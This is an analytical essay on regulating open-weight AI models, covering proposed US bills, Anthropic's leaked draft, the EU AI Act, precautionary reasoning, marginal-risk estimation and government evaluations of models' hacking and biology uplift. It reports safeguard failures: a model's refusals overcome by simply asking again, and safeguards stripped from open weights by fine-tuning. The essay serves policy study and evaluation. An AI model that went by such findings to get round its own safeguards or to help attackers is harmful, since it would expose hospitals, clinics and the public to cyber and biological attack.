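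The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office defined an acceptable level of protection as enough to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This definition helps open-weight models in one respect, because it counts benefits to people who never pay the developer. But adding up benefits and risks across everyone can hide who gains and who loses. A model that saved ten million users a little time each could pass this test even though it put a few thousand strangers in danger. A rule to protect third parties would also include a test of whether those strangers could be compensated.

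SAFE proposes the most extensive testing. Government evaluators would examine a model before the company used it internally and again before it gave anyone else access. This could help with open weights in particular, because companies often use a model internally for some time before publishing it, so officials would have longer to run the fine-tuning tests needed for worst-case analysis. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs says companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties.

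The bill's weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this a very long wait given how fast AI is advancing. The delay matters even more for open weights, because weights that developers publish during those 18 months will stay in circulation even if they don't meet the new standards.

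Neither the comparison by Hashim and colleagues nor the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE outline describes a separate rule for open weights. If the general rules apply to open-weight models, an emergency order after release would be much less effective against them than against closed models. MONITOR's approval requirement therefore suits open-weight models best, although it also gives officials the most opportunity to delay harmless ones.

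### Approval without a law

American developers already face something close to MONITOR's system. In the summer of 2026, the government asked OpenAI to give its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners before releasing them more widely. OpenAI agreed, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, argues that this made government approval of such releases an established practice.

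The rules behind the practice were still secret in October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models they covered. OpenAI could call the White House and ask, but a university laboratory or small company that wants to publish weights is less likely to get an answer. It may decide not to publish a harmless model because it can't tell whether it needs permission. A licensing law would at least have to specify which models it covered, and a developer could challenge a refusal.

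The Senate bill that Stan described in September would also give developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block a model first, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court, so the weights would stay unpublished while the judge considered the case.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's leaked October draft reverses that sequence. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department could not block a model on its own authority. It would have to petition a federal court and show that the model posed a risk that met all of these conditions:

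- The risk is foreseeable and imminent.
- It involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- It comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

No other agency or official could suspend the model. Independent evaluators would check developers' models and have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk. A developer could pay its own evaluator if the payment did not depend on the result.

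Hashim argued that this would make dangerous models very hard to block. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, so the judge would not have to give their expertise special weight. The judge would also have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider how the public might suffer without a block. He thought the draft would probably make a court order against a model harder to get than under existing law, because it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk.

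Critics also found the evaluators too weak. FRONTIER would license them, but Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least demanding audits. If an audit revealed a new kind of danger, only Congress, not the Commerce Department, could write a standard for it.

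There is a reasonable case for involving a court. A government that can block any model without a judge's approval can use that power to punish a company it dislikes, and a judge can ask for evidence. Anthropic had already had to take two models offline that summer because of export controls. Open-weight developers often have little money for lobbying, so they might need this protection more than Anthropic does. Hashim suspects that Anthropic wrote the draft with its own treatment by the administration in mind, though he thinks the draft has good provisions on security, containment failures and the risks of automated AI research.

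But a court can protect developers without resolving every doubt in their favor. For example, Congress could let the department block a model for 30 days and require it to persuade a judge before the block expires. Congress could also tell the judge to weigh the harm of wrongly blocking a model against the harm of wrongly allowing its release.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded within days that the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future policy proposals would address some of the other criticisms. His response did not change the conditions for blocking a model.

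### What "imminent" means for an open-weight model

The most serious difficulty for open weights is the word "imminent". A developer might publish a model with strong biological abilities when nobody is planning an attack. Six months later, someone could download the weights, spend two months removing the safeguards and then start work on a pathogen. By the time the attack was imminent in any ordinary sense, a court order against the developer would be useless. Before the release, when an order could still have worked, the department would have had to tell the judge that it knew of no attacker and no date for an attack.

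The imminence requirement makes much more sense for a closed model, because officials can leave it on the market until they have evidence of a particular danger and then ask a court to suspend it. A judge could perhaps apply the rule to open weights by treating the release itself as the imminent event, but the developer's lawyers would object that publishing a file injures nobody. A safer legal test for open weights would be whether anyone could still prevent the harm after publication. If nobody could, it shouldn't matter whether the attack is likely to come next week or next year.

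A similar problem arises while a case is pending. Unless the judge issued a temporary order blocking release, the developer could publish the model before the ruling, and a decision in the department's favor would then come too late to prevent the release.

### Severe harms below the threshold

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from California, whose AI laws use similar thresholds. Any threshold will look arbitrary for cases just above or below it, but legislators need one because blocking a release takes the model away from everybody and should require more than a fear of occasional crime. Which harms count toward the thresholds matters more than whether the first is set at 50 people or 40.

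Dividing $1 billion by 50 gives $20 million per person. A threshold built this way treats money and lives as interchangeable. A cyberattack that destroyed $1.1 billion of insured property would meet the threshold, but one that killed 45 patients and did little other damage would not.

Whether harm is counted per incident or in total can make a larger difference. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, counts the casualties of a single incident. Suppose a newly published model lets 100 criminals each attack a hospital, and each attack kills three patients. The model has contributed to 300 deaths, six times the threshold, but no single attack comes near it. Ransomware tends to do harm through many separate crimes with the same tool. If legislators want the threshold to cover such a model, they have to count the total harm it is likely to cause over a period such as a year.

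A model with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a million deaths would cause 1,000 deaths on average, while a model nearly certain to cause 40 deaths would cause about 40. Under Anthropic's draft, the department might lose its case against the first model because the danger was too remote, and against the second because the harm was too small. If the law multiplied probability by harm, as Nozick considered doing, the department could at least show that the first model was worse.

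Other severe harms fail the test because of how they are caused. A model that produced sexual deepfakes of 100,000 women would not qualify under any of the draft's three headings. The high threshold does less damage in this case, because the draft leaves child-safety and civil-rights laws in place and a legislature can still pass a targeted ban on models built to make such deepfakes. Hospitals have less protection against ransomware, because the draft would override some state laws on outside evaluation and incident reporting. Those laws offer the best chance of discovering that a model is helping ransomware gangs before many people die.

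A court that can only block a model or allow its release will also handle moderate dangers badly. Tse and colleagues would put a model that made hospital attacks somewhat easier in the yellow zone, where the developer could give it to security teams for a while before publishing anything. A regulator that could order such a delay, or warn hospitals before the release, could act on a risk of 20 deaths without having to claim that it was a risk of 50.

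### The European Union's two levels

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines systemic risk without a casualty threshold. The risk must arise from the most advanced general-purpose models, be able to spread widely, and significantly affect the European market because of the model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This is broad enough to include harms that kill nobody, such as discrimination on a very large scale.

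The developer of a general-purpose model normally has to write technical documentation for regulators and explain the model to companies that build on it. The Act waives both duties for a model without systemic risk if the developer releases it under a free licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publishes its weights and information on its architecture and use. The developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

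A model with systemic risk loses this exemption, however open it is. Its developer must test it, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. There is little point in protecting the weights from theft once the developer has published them.

The law presumes that a model is advanced enough to count if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models below the line. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each active parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training text. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it would reach the line at about 16 trillion tokens:

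6 × 104 billion × 16 trillion ≈ 10²⁵

Developers of large models commonly report training on that much text or more. The strictest rules are therefore likely to apply to the largest open-weight models but not to most of the smaller ones.

The EU still does not require approval before release. A developer whose model crosses the threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks, but the developer runs the tests and can publish without waiting for a reply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines, evaluate models, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. For open weights, a recall order would affect only the official downloads.

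## The view that the most capable models should not be released

Some advocates of stricter rules would bar developers from publishing the weights of models above a certain level of capability unless the developers can prove that publication is safe. They want this rule because a recall order cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded.

Case-by-case testing and a presumption against release lead to different decisions only when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose experts test a model for three months and still disagree about whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. If the government must prove danger to block a release, the developer can publish the weights. Under a presumption against release, the weights stay private until there is better evidence. The MONITOR Act's licensing rule would work this way if officials refused approval whenever they were in doubt.

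The presumption is much narrower than a general ban. The developer of a translation model or a small model that runs on a phone could publish it without asking permission. Even the developer of a very capable model could sell access to it as a closed service.

### Who holds this view

David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, put forward an early version of this view. His *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI* (Harris, 2023) called for a pause on all new open-weight releases until developers met a list of safety requirements. After that, developers would need a licence for any model above a threshold, and a regulator could block a model that failed its tests. Harris did not think every open-weight model was dangerous, and wanted developers to be free to publish once they could show that nobody could use their models for harm.

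Harris's suggested thresholds show how quickly such a rule can come to cover more models. A model would have counted as higher-risk if it had more than 10 billion parameters or cost more than $100,000 to train. Kimi K3 has 280 times that many parameters, and many much smaller models would also exceed one of the limits. Harris expected a standards body to keep adjusting the criteria. Without those adjustments, his rule would by now be close to a general ban.

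In its 2023 testimony to the US Senate, OpenAI also supported licensing or registration for the most capable models, according to Commey. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes a more moderate proposal for tiers of release, in which a developer may open a model only as far as it has shown to be safe. Transformer's article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that developers currently decide this alone, with no shared standards.

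The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) holds the strongest version of this view. The non-profit expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with present methods. In its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), MIRI said that the models of the time probably posed no catastrophic risk but that future ones might. It asked for robust evaluations to establish whether releasing a model's weights was safe.

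The following year, MIRI's governance team proposed stopping such models from being built at all. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times that many. The limit would apply to open and closed models alike, but part of the reasoning for it bears on open weights. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model, because once one exists, governments would have to control everyone who runs it, which is more invasive than controlling the few who can train one. If the weights were public, governments might have to monitor computers all over the world.

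Few people campaign specifically against open weights. In August 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander looked for leaders of the opposition and found nobody who admitted to being one. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that most AI safety organisations have stayed neutral. A few have proposed policies that would rule out open weights, but they treat this as an unfortunate side effect rather than a goal.

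### What a developer would have to prove

A presumption against release, like a mandatory test, amounts to a ban if no developer can meet its standard of proof. MIRI said in 2024 that there was no reliable way to rule out unexpected capabilities in a trained model. A law that demanded certainty would therefore prevent the release of any capable model.

Harris proposed the more usable standard that removing a model's safeguards should not be significantly cheaper than training a similar model from scratch. If training would cost $50 million and an attacker can remove the safeguards for $500, the model fails. If removing them would cost $45 million, the model could pass, because its release gives the attacker very little. A model that lacked the dangerous ability even after determined fine-tuning could pass whether or not its safeguards held.

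The law also has to define "most capable". One option is to compare each model with the best in existence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the leading closed models are less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones. A presumption covering every model within a year of the best would therefore cover the top open-weight models now but allow their release before long. This delay makes sense if it gives defenders time to prepare, but less so for a model that could help start a pandemic, because that model would be just as dangerous after a better one appeared.

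A fixed threshold, such as a set amount of training computation, would not expire in this way, but it would cover more models every year as ordinary ones grew larger. It would be better to tie the presumption to particular abilities, such as helping with the practical steps of making a pathogen. Regulators would then need to test for those abilities, and this view would differ from the testing view mainly in what happens when the results are unclear.

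American courts would also review a licensing law, since it would restrict publication. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment may give models some protection but does not rule out regulation.

### Expected value and the worst outcome

Take a model that would bring society a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but has a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of 200. Its expected value, the average result weighted by probability, is zero if the developer publishes it now:

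2 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = 0

The maximin rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It rules out publication here, because publishing could leave society 180 worse off, while withholding leaves it where it was. Maximin would still rule out publication if the chance of that loss were one in a million, even though publishing would then be worth almost 20 on average. This is a strong reason not to use maximin when the probabilities are known.

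Perhaps nobody knows whether the chance of a catastrophe is one in ten or one in a million. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. Farber (2022) warns in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* that leaving a catastrophe out of a cost-benefit analysis because nobody can quantify its likelihood can badly skew the result.

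In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle, which draws on John Rawls. Gardiner would avoid the worst outcome when there are no reliable probabilities, people could hardly accept that outcome, and they care little about what they give up to avoid it. The threat must also be realistic, so a regulator cannot block a model because of a disaster that is merely imaginable.

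Sunstein doubts that people will often care little about what they give up. He argues that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Supporters of maximin once applied it to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, examples that Sunstein thinks now look badly dated. A society that paid to remove every catastrophe it could imagine might also have no money left to address very likely harms. Sunstein's earlier article *Maximin* concludes that the rule is generally a bad one for regulators because it tends to reduce well-being.

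He does accept a limited form, which he calls a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. Under it, strong precautions are reasonable when one option's worst outcome is much worse than the other's, the options' possible gains are not hugely different, and the burden of caution is not too great. Regulators can often judge roughly whether these conditions hold even when they cannot estimate the probabilities.

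Withholding weights fits these conditions better than stopping AI development would, because people can still use the model through a closed service. They lose what only the weights provide, such as local use, independence from the developer and the chance to study the parameters. That loss might be tolerable to avoid a pandemic, but it would be hard to justify for a model whose worst likely effect was more phishing.

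Scher and colleagues cannot defend their treaty in the same way, since nobody would get the benefits of a model that was never trained. They acknowledge this loss but argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction, which they say many experts find plausible, is too high to accept.

### What waiting is worth

Sunstein has also defended a separate principle for irreversible harm, under which it is worth paying something to keep an option open. This does not depend on assuming the worst. Suppose that waiting one period would reveal whether the model in the example would cause the loss. The developer gives up the first period's benefit of 10. If the news is good, which has a 90 per cent chance, it publishes and society gains 10 in the second period. If the news is bad, it withholds the model and society loses nothing more:

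0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Waiting is worth 9 and publishing now is worth 0, so the developer should wait.

The answer changes if other models would do much of the damage anyway. If substitutes would cause four-fifths of the loss, publishing adds only 40 to it:

2 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 16

Waiting is still worth 9, because the developer still loses the first period and withholds the model if the news is bad, so publishing now is better. People can agree about how dangerous a model is but disagree about releasing it because they disagree about the substitutes.

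A regulator may be able to decide without knowing the exact probability. In the version without substitutes, waiting is better whenever the chance of the loss is above about 5 per cent. If experts could agree only that the chance was between 6 and 30 per cent, the regulator could still conclude that waiting was better. Sunstein recommends this method, called breakeven analysis, when the uncertainty is bounded.

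All of the benefit of waiting in this example comes from learning something. If the delay revealed nothing, the developer would face a 10 per cent chance of losing 200 for only one remaining period of benefit, and should never publish. A poor test is not much better. If it missed half of all dangerous models, even a model that passed would be slightly too risky to publish:

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 = −0.5

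A test that caught 90 per cent of dangerous models would make waiting worth 7.1. So a presumption against release is of little use unless someone uses the delay to improve the tests or try the model out under supervision. The presumption should also come up for review. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues that restricting access to models can undermine safety, recommends that AI rules expire unless the authorities renew them, because threats change.

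This arithmetic, like the test in the July FRONTIER Act, allows a benefit to the model's users to offset a loss to third parties, even if the 200 stands for deaths that no money could compensate for.

### Caution on both sides

Withholding a model can also lead to disaster. Without it, a hospital's security team might miss a flaw that an attacker later finds with another model, or researchers might develop a treatment too late. If officials must avoid any action that could lead to catastrophe, they may be unable to either allow the release or forbid it. Sunstein raises a similar problem for maximin, since eliminating one worst case can create other risks of unknown probability.

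Officials can compare the danger of releasing a model's weights with the danger of withholding them by asking which is worse, which is more realistic and which they could still correct. Withholding is usually the easier mistake to correct, although publishing later will not help anyone who died in the meantime. Closed access also reduces the harm from withholding, because hospital security teams and medical researchers can use the model without the weights.

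Closed access, however, increases the danger that a few companies will control the best models and everyone else will have to use them on those companies' terms. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the difference between being "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse parts of their treaty, but reply that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater threat to freedom. That reply supports a treaty that also restrains the leading closed developers, but not a presumption that applies only to open weights, because the presumption would leave those developers with models nobody else could own. Harris suggested publicly funded AI infrastructure and antitrust rules as partial remedies.

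### Attack and defence in biology

The presumption against release is easiest to defend for biological weapons, where Anthropic fears that attackers could move much faster than defenders. When someone finds a flaw in a program, the maker can often send a fix to millions of computers within days. To stop a new disease, people have to detect it, develop and test a vaccine, manufacture billions of doses and deliver them. Covid-19 vaccines arrived exceptionally quickly, but more than a million people had died before vaccination campaigns began in December 2020.

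Scher and colleagues suggest that defence against biological weapons may never be practical. They add that even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may act before defences are ready. In that case, delaying release could help even if nobody learned anything new about the model. Harris wanted companies that supply custom DNA to tighten their practices while releases were paused. If such defences cut the possible loss in the earlier example from 200 to 50, publishing in the second period would be worth 5 on average. But a period might last several years in practice, and by then the model would be obsolete.

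Critics reply that there is little evidence that open-weight models add much to this risk. Zhang reports that open models do nearly as well as the best closed ones on some tests of biological knowledge, but an attacker also has to obtain materials, work with them successfully and make the disease spread. People who have tried have mostly failed. Alexander points out that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents by non-state attackers is zero.

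He therefore prefers to wait for a warning. He expects AI to make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective, so the first AI-assisted attack might kill two people instead of one. Governments would then panic and ban everything. He thinks campaigning for a ban before then would use up political goodwill and fail anyway.

This would be a reasonable plan for closed models, but a ban after the first attack would leave the attacker's open-weight model in circulation, along with every other model developers had published by then. The ban would work only if none of those models could help with a much larger attack, even after further fine-tuning or in the hands of someone more skilled. Alexander also concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning.

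The physical obstacles are still a good reason not to presume that every capable model is dangerous. But if experts have tested whether a model helps novices with the practical work and cannot agree on the result, the doubt should count against release, because an unnecessary delay would do much less harm than a pandemic.

### The comparison with weapons treaties

Most governments have already agreed to give up biological and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has done the same for chemical weapons since 1997. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), Scher and colleagues' draft treaty borrows its short-notice inspections and procedure for settling disputes from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

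These conventions show that governments can agree to a ban in advance instead of punishing each attack. But they do not ban everything that could become a weapon. A laboratory may keep a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine, and a factory may use a toxic chemical to make plastic. An open-weight model is more like the microbe than the weapon, since most people who download it have a harmless purpose. The safety rules for laboratories that hold such microbes are therefore a better comparison than the conventions. These rules may require secure storage, records and checks on staff. A developer could apply similar rules to a closed model, but nobody could apply them to weights that anyone can download.

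Governments also gave up relatively little when they renounced germ weapons, which are hard to aim and can infect the side that uses them. This comes close to meeting Gardiner's condition that people care little about what they lose. A government that restricted capable open-weight models would give up something many more people want.

Enforcement is also harder than it is for chemical weapons, because model weights are easy to copy. Every chemical shell requires materials, a factory and storage, so inspectors can count shells and watch workers destroy them. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons that the treaty's members had declared. Deleting one copy of a model does nothing to the others, and making another costs almost nothing. A state that lets a developer publish a dangerous model also arms anyone who can run it, whereas secret chemical weapons mainly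 arm the state that makes them. The ban on biological weapons has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining it.

Harris preferred to compare advanced models with nuclear weapons, which governments try to keep in as few hands as possible even though they cannot eliminate them all. He thought very few hostile groups could train an advanced model, while hundreds or thousands of others could misuse a published one. This is a good argument for blocking publication, even though some states would build their own models. It is much less useful to governments once the weights are public.

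Governments could still control the equipment needed to run a large model. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that an American ban could reach hosting sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, though not facilities abroad. Scher and colleagues would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility. They chose this limit to prevent secret training, but it would probably also apply to anyone running Kimi K3 on the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends.

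Hardware controls weaken as AI becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls each year to a third of what it was. To keep the same level of control, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about two after two years. Eventually governments would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues consider such monitoring morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they would restrict some AI research to prevent the need for it. Restricting research is a much greater intrusion than stopping a developer from publishing a file.

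## How much harm a release adds

Banning a model's release protects nobody if attackers can do the same damage with a model that is already public. To judge whether a ban is worthwhile, a regulator needs to know the release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that already posed by other models and tools.

### Estimating marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step method for estimating marginal risk. One of its worked examples is sexual images made of people without their consent.

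1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how. Here it is individuals or online groups making images of public figures or people they know.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. People had long used Photoshop for this, and by 2020 an automated account on the messaging app Telegram had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Consider existing defences. Social media platforms can take the images down, and a non-profit helps them coordinate.
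4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. Someone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once they share that version, people with no technical skill can use it. A closed developer can refuse such requests, but users of an open model can easily get round its safeguards.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk. Many of these models run on a laptop or phone, so Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop them spreading. They thought a crackdown on versions tuned for sexual images was still feasible.
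6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. For instance, even if the large platforms remove the images, people may share them through encrypted or anonymous channels.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open image models added considerable risk, but that open models that search software for security flaws did not. Attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could run the same tools first, and nobody had shown that an attacker had succeeded with an open model. That was a fair judgement in February 2024, but attackers have since begun using open-weight models to find and exploit flaws.

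"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against its six steps for assessing risk and found six of them incomplete. An incomplete study leaves open how much of the danger comes from publishing the model, and it does not show that the danger is small.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot settle a release decision on its own. It does not weigh the added harm against the benefits of publishing, and it cannot cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of.

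### Choosing a baseline

How much harm a release adds depends heavily on the baseline, which is what attackers could use if the developer withheld the model. Suppose that after a release, attackers carry out 100 successful attacks a year. The table uses invented numbers to show how many of those attacks the release adds under four baselines.

| What attackers could use without the release | Attacks without the release | Attacks the release adds |
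|---|---|---|
| Neither AI nor web search | 10 | 90 |
| Web search | 40 | 60 |
| Web search and closed models | 70 | 30 |
| Web search, closed models and existing open-weight models | 95 | 5 |

A campaigner could say that a release adds 90 attacks and its developer could say 5, even if they agree on all the facts, because they are using different baselines. Zhang warns that marginal-risk results can be misleading because people often find it hard to agree on a baseline.

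The last row applies to a regulator deciding whether to block this one model, because attackers will keep the tools they already have. A developer choosing between publishing the weights and selling access to the same model needs a different comparison. If attackers could trick the closed service into helping with two more attacks, there would be 97 attacks without publication, and publishing the weights would add three. Kapoor and colleagues recommend comparisons of this kind so that nobody assumes closed models are safe.

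Comparing a model with web search shows whether AI gives attackers any additional help. Most studies of biological risk make this comparison, often with closed models, so they reveal little about the effect of releasing a model's weights.

### How far open models trail at hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

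AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need deep expertise. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. Safeguards hardly slowed the tests. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but asking again was usually enough.

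The price difference was much larger than the difference in ability. At the developers' advertised prices, one run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network cost:

- about $85 with Opus 4.5 or its successor, Opus 4.6
- about $46 with GLM-5.2
- $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro

An attacker could therefore buy about 71 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra runs are no use if the model fails at a difficult step every time, but they are much more useful to a criminal who does not care which organisation he robs, because he can try 1,000 poorly defended targets for $1,190 instead of $85,000.

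Openness only partly explains the low price. A company could sell access to a closed model just as cheaply, but it could also close an attacker's account.

A gap in months measures how long defenders have to prepare before attackers can download something similar to today's best closed models. The number of attacks a release adds can't be worked out from the gap alone, because it also depends on how well closed models' safeguards keep attackers out. The gap may also have changed since July. AISI warned that its results were not a prediction of whether open models would match the big advances that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. On 1 December, KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built.

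### What Kimi K3 added

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 together. CAISI (2026) first published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It measures how far a model can get in turning a flaw into a working attack. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. The other test is AISI's simulated company network. The table combines CAISI's results with the scores in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

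| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of ten attempts.

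Kimi K3 took an attacker six steps further on average than GLM-5.2 did, but no further than the closed models did. However, the testers switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the table does not show what an ordinary criminal could get from them. Kimi K3's own safeguards stopped neither kind of attack. If the closed models' safeguards stop most criminals, Kimi K3 adds more risk than the table suggests.

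The results could also understate what a skilled attacker could do with Kimi K3. The institutes called them preliminary and ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They also had not fine-tuned a downloaded copy, as an attacker might.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones, because nobody was defending it and it was built with a path for the attacker to follow. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access to the network. A rural clinic with old computers might be such a target, and patients could die if an attack shut it down. The test is good evidence for requiring better security at clinics, but much weaker evidence that Kimi K3 could help someone attack a well-defended power grid.

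Kimi K3 did worse at hacking than on general tests, and The Decoder suggests its training data as the reason. A White House official alleged that Moonshot trained the model largely on Claude's answers. If so, the data would have contained few examples of advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such requests. If this explanation is right, safeguards on closed models also limit what open models learn from them.

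### Whether models help people make biological weapons

In 2023 Anjali Gopal and colleagues gave an early warning about open-weight models and biological weapons. They had volunteers ask a version of Meta's Llama 2 with its safeguards removed how to obtain a pandemic virus, and it gave some of them nearly all the key information. Kapoor and colleagues replied that such information was already on the internet, so the study had not shown that publishing the model added any risk.

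Other researchers did compare models with the internet. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that its GPT-4 model gave at most a slight advantage, too small to be statistically significant, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The research institute RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without AI. Some later studies were done in laboratories, but they were so small that they could easily miss a real effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an Anthropic study with eight participants, which found no evidence that AI helped, and a pilot with ten, in which the group using AI did somewhat better.

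In August 2025, before publishing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested the worst case for an open release by fine-tuning them for dangerous tasks, as an attacker might. By Zhang's account, the larger model scored 1.2 percentage points below o3, a leading closed OpenAI model, on a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI published the weights even though, Zhang reports, it had concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

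The baseline again makes a large difference. An attacker might have found gpt-oss much more helpful than web search, but it could have added only a little over the other open models on this test. A test score also does not show whether a beginner could do the physical work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology, in the largest public trial of its kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on a series of tasks that stood in for making a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use leading closed models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

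Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). People in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Those with AI did get further on most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was wide, from 0.74 times (which would mean that AI made people less successful) to 2.62 times.

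Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found from the participants' notebooks and chats that wrong materials and methods help explain this result. Some readers had taken it as proof that biology depends on manual skill, which a chatbot cannot teach. On one task, 56 people with AI seemed to have chosen the right materials, but only 12 finished it. According to their notebooks, only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, so the success rate among those who were properly prepared was up to 41 per cent, not the 21 per cent that the original figures implied. The models had often given wrong advice about these choices, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

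AI models already make beginners much more accurate at biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16.

It is therefore too early to conclude that current models give beginners little help in the laboratory. The best trial tested models that are now more than a year old, and it was too small to detect a modest effect reliably. That would matter little for phishing, where banks can refund the victims of a few extra frauds. It matters a great deal for a pandemic. Suppose 100 people each have a one-in-10,000 chance of starting a pandemic that kills a million people. The average toll is 10,000 deaths:

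100 × 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

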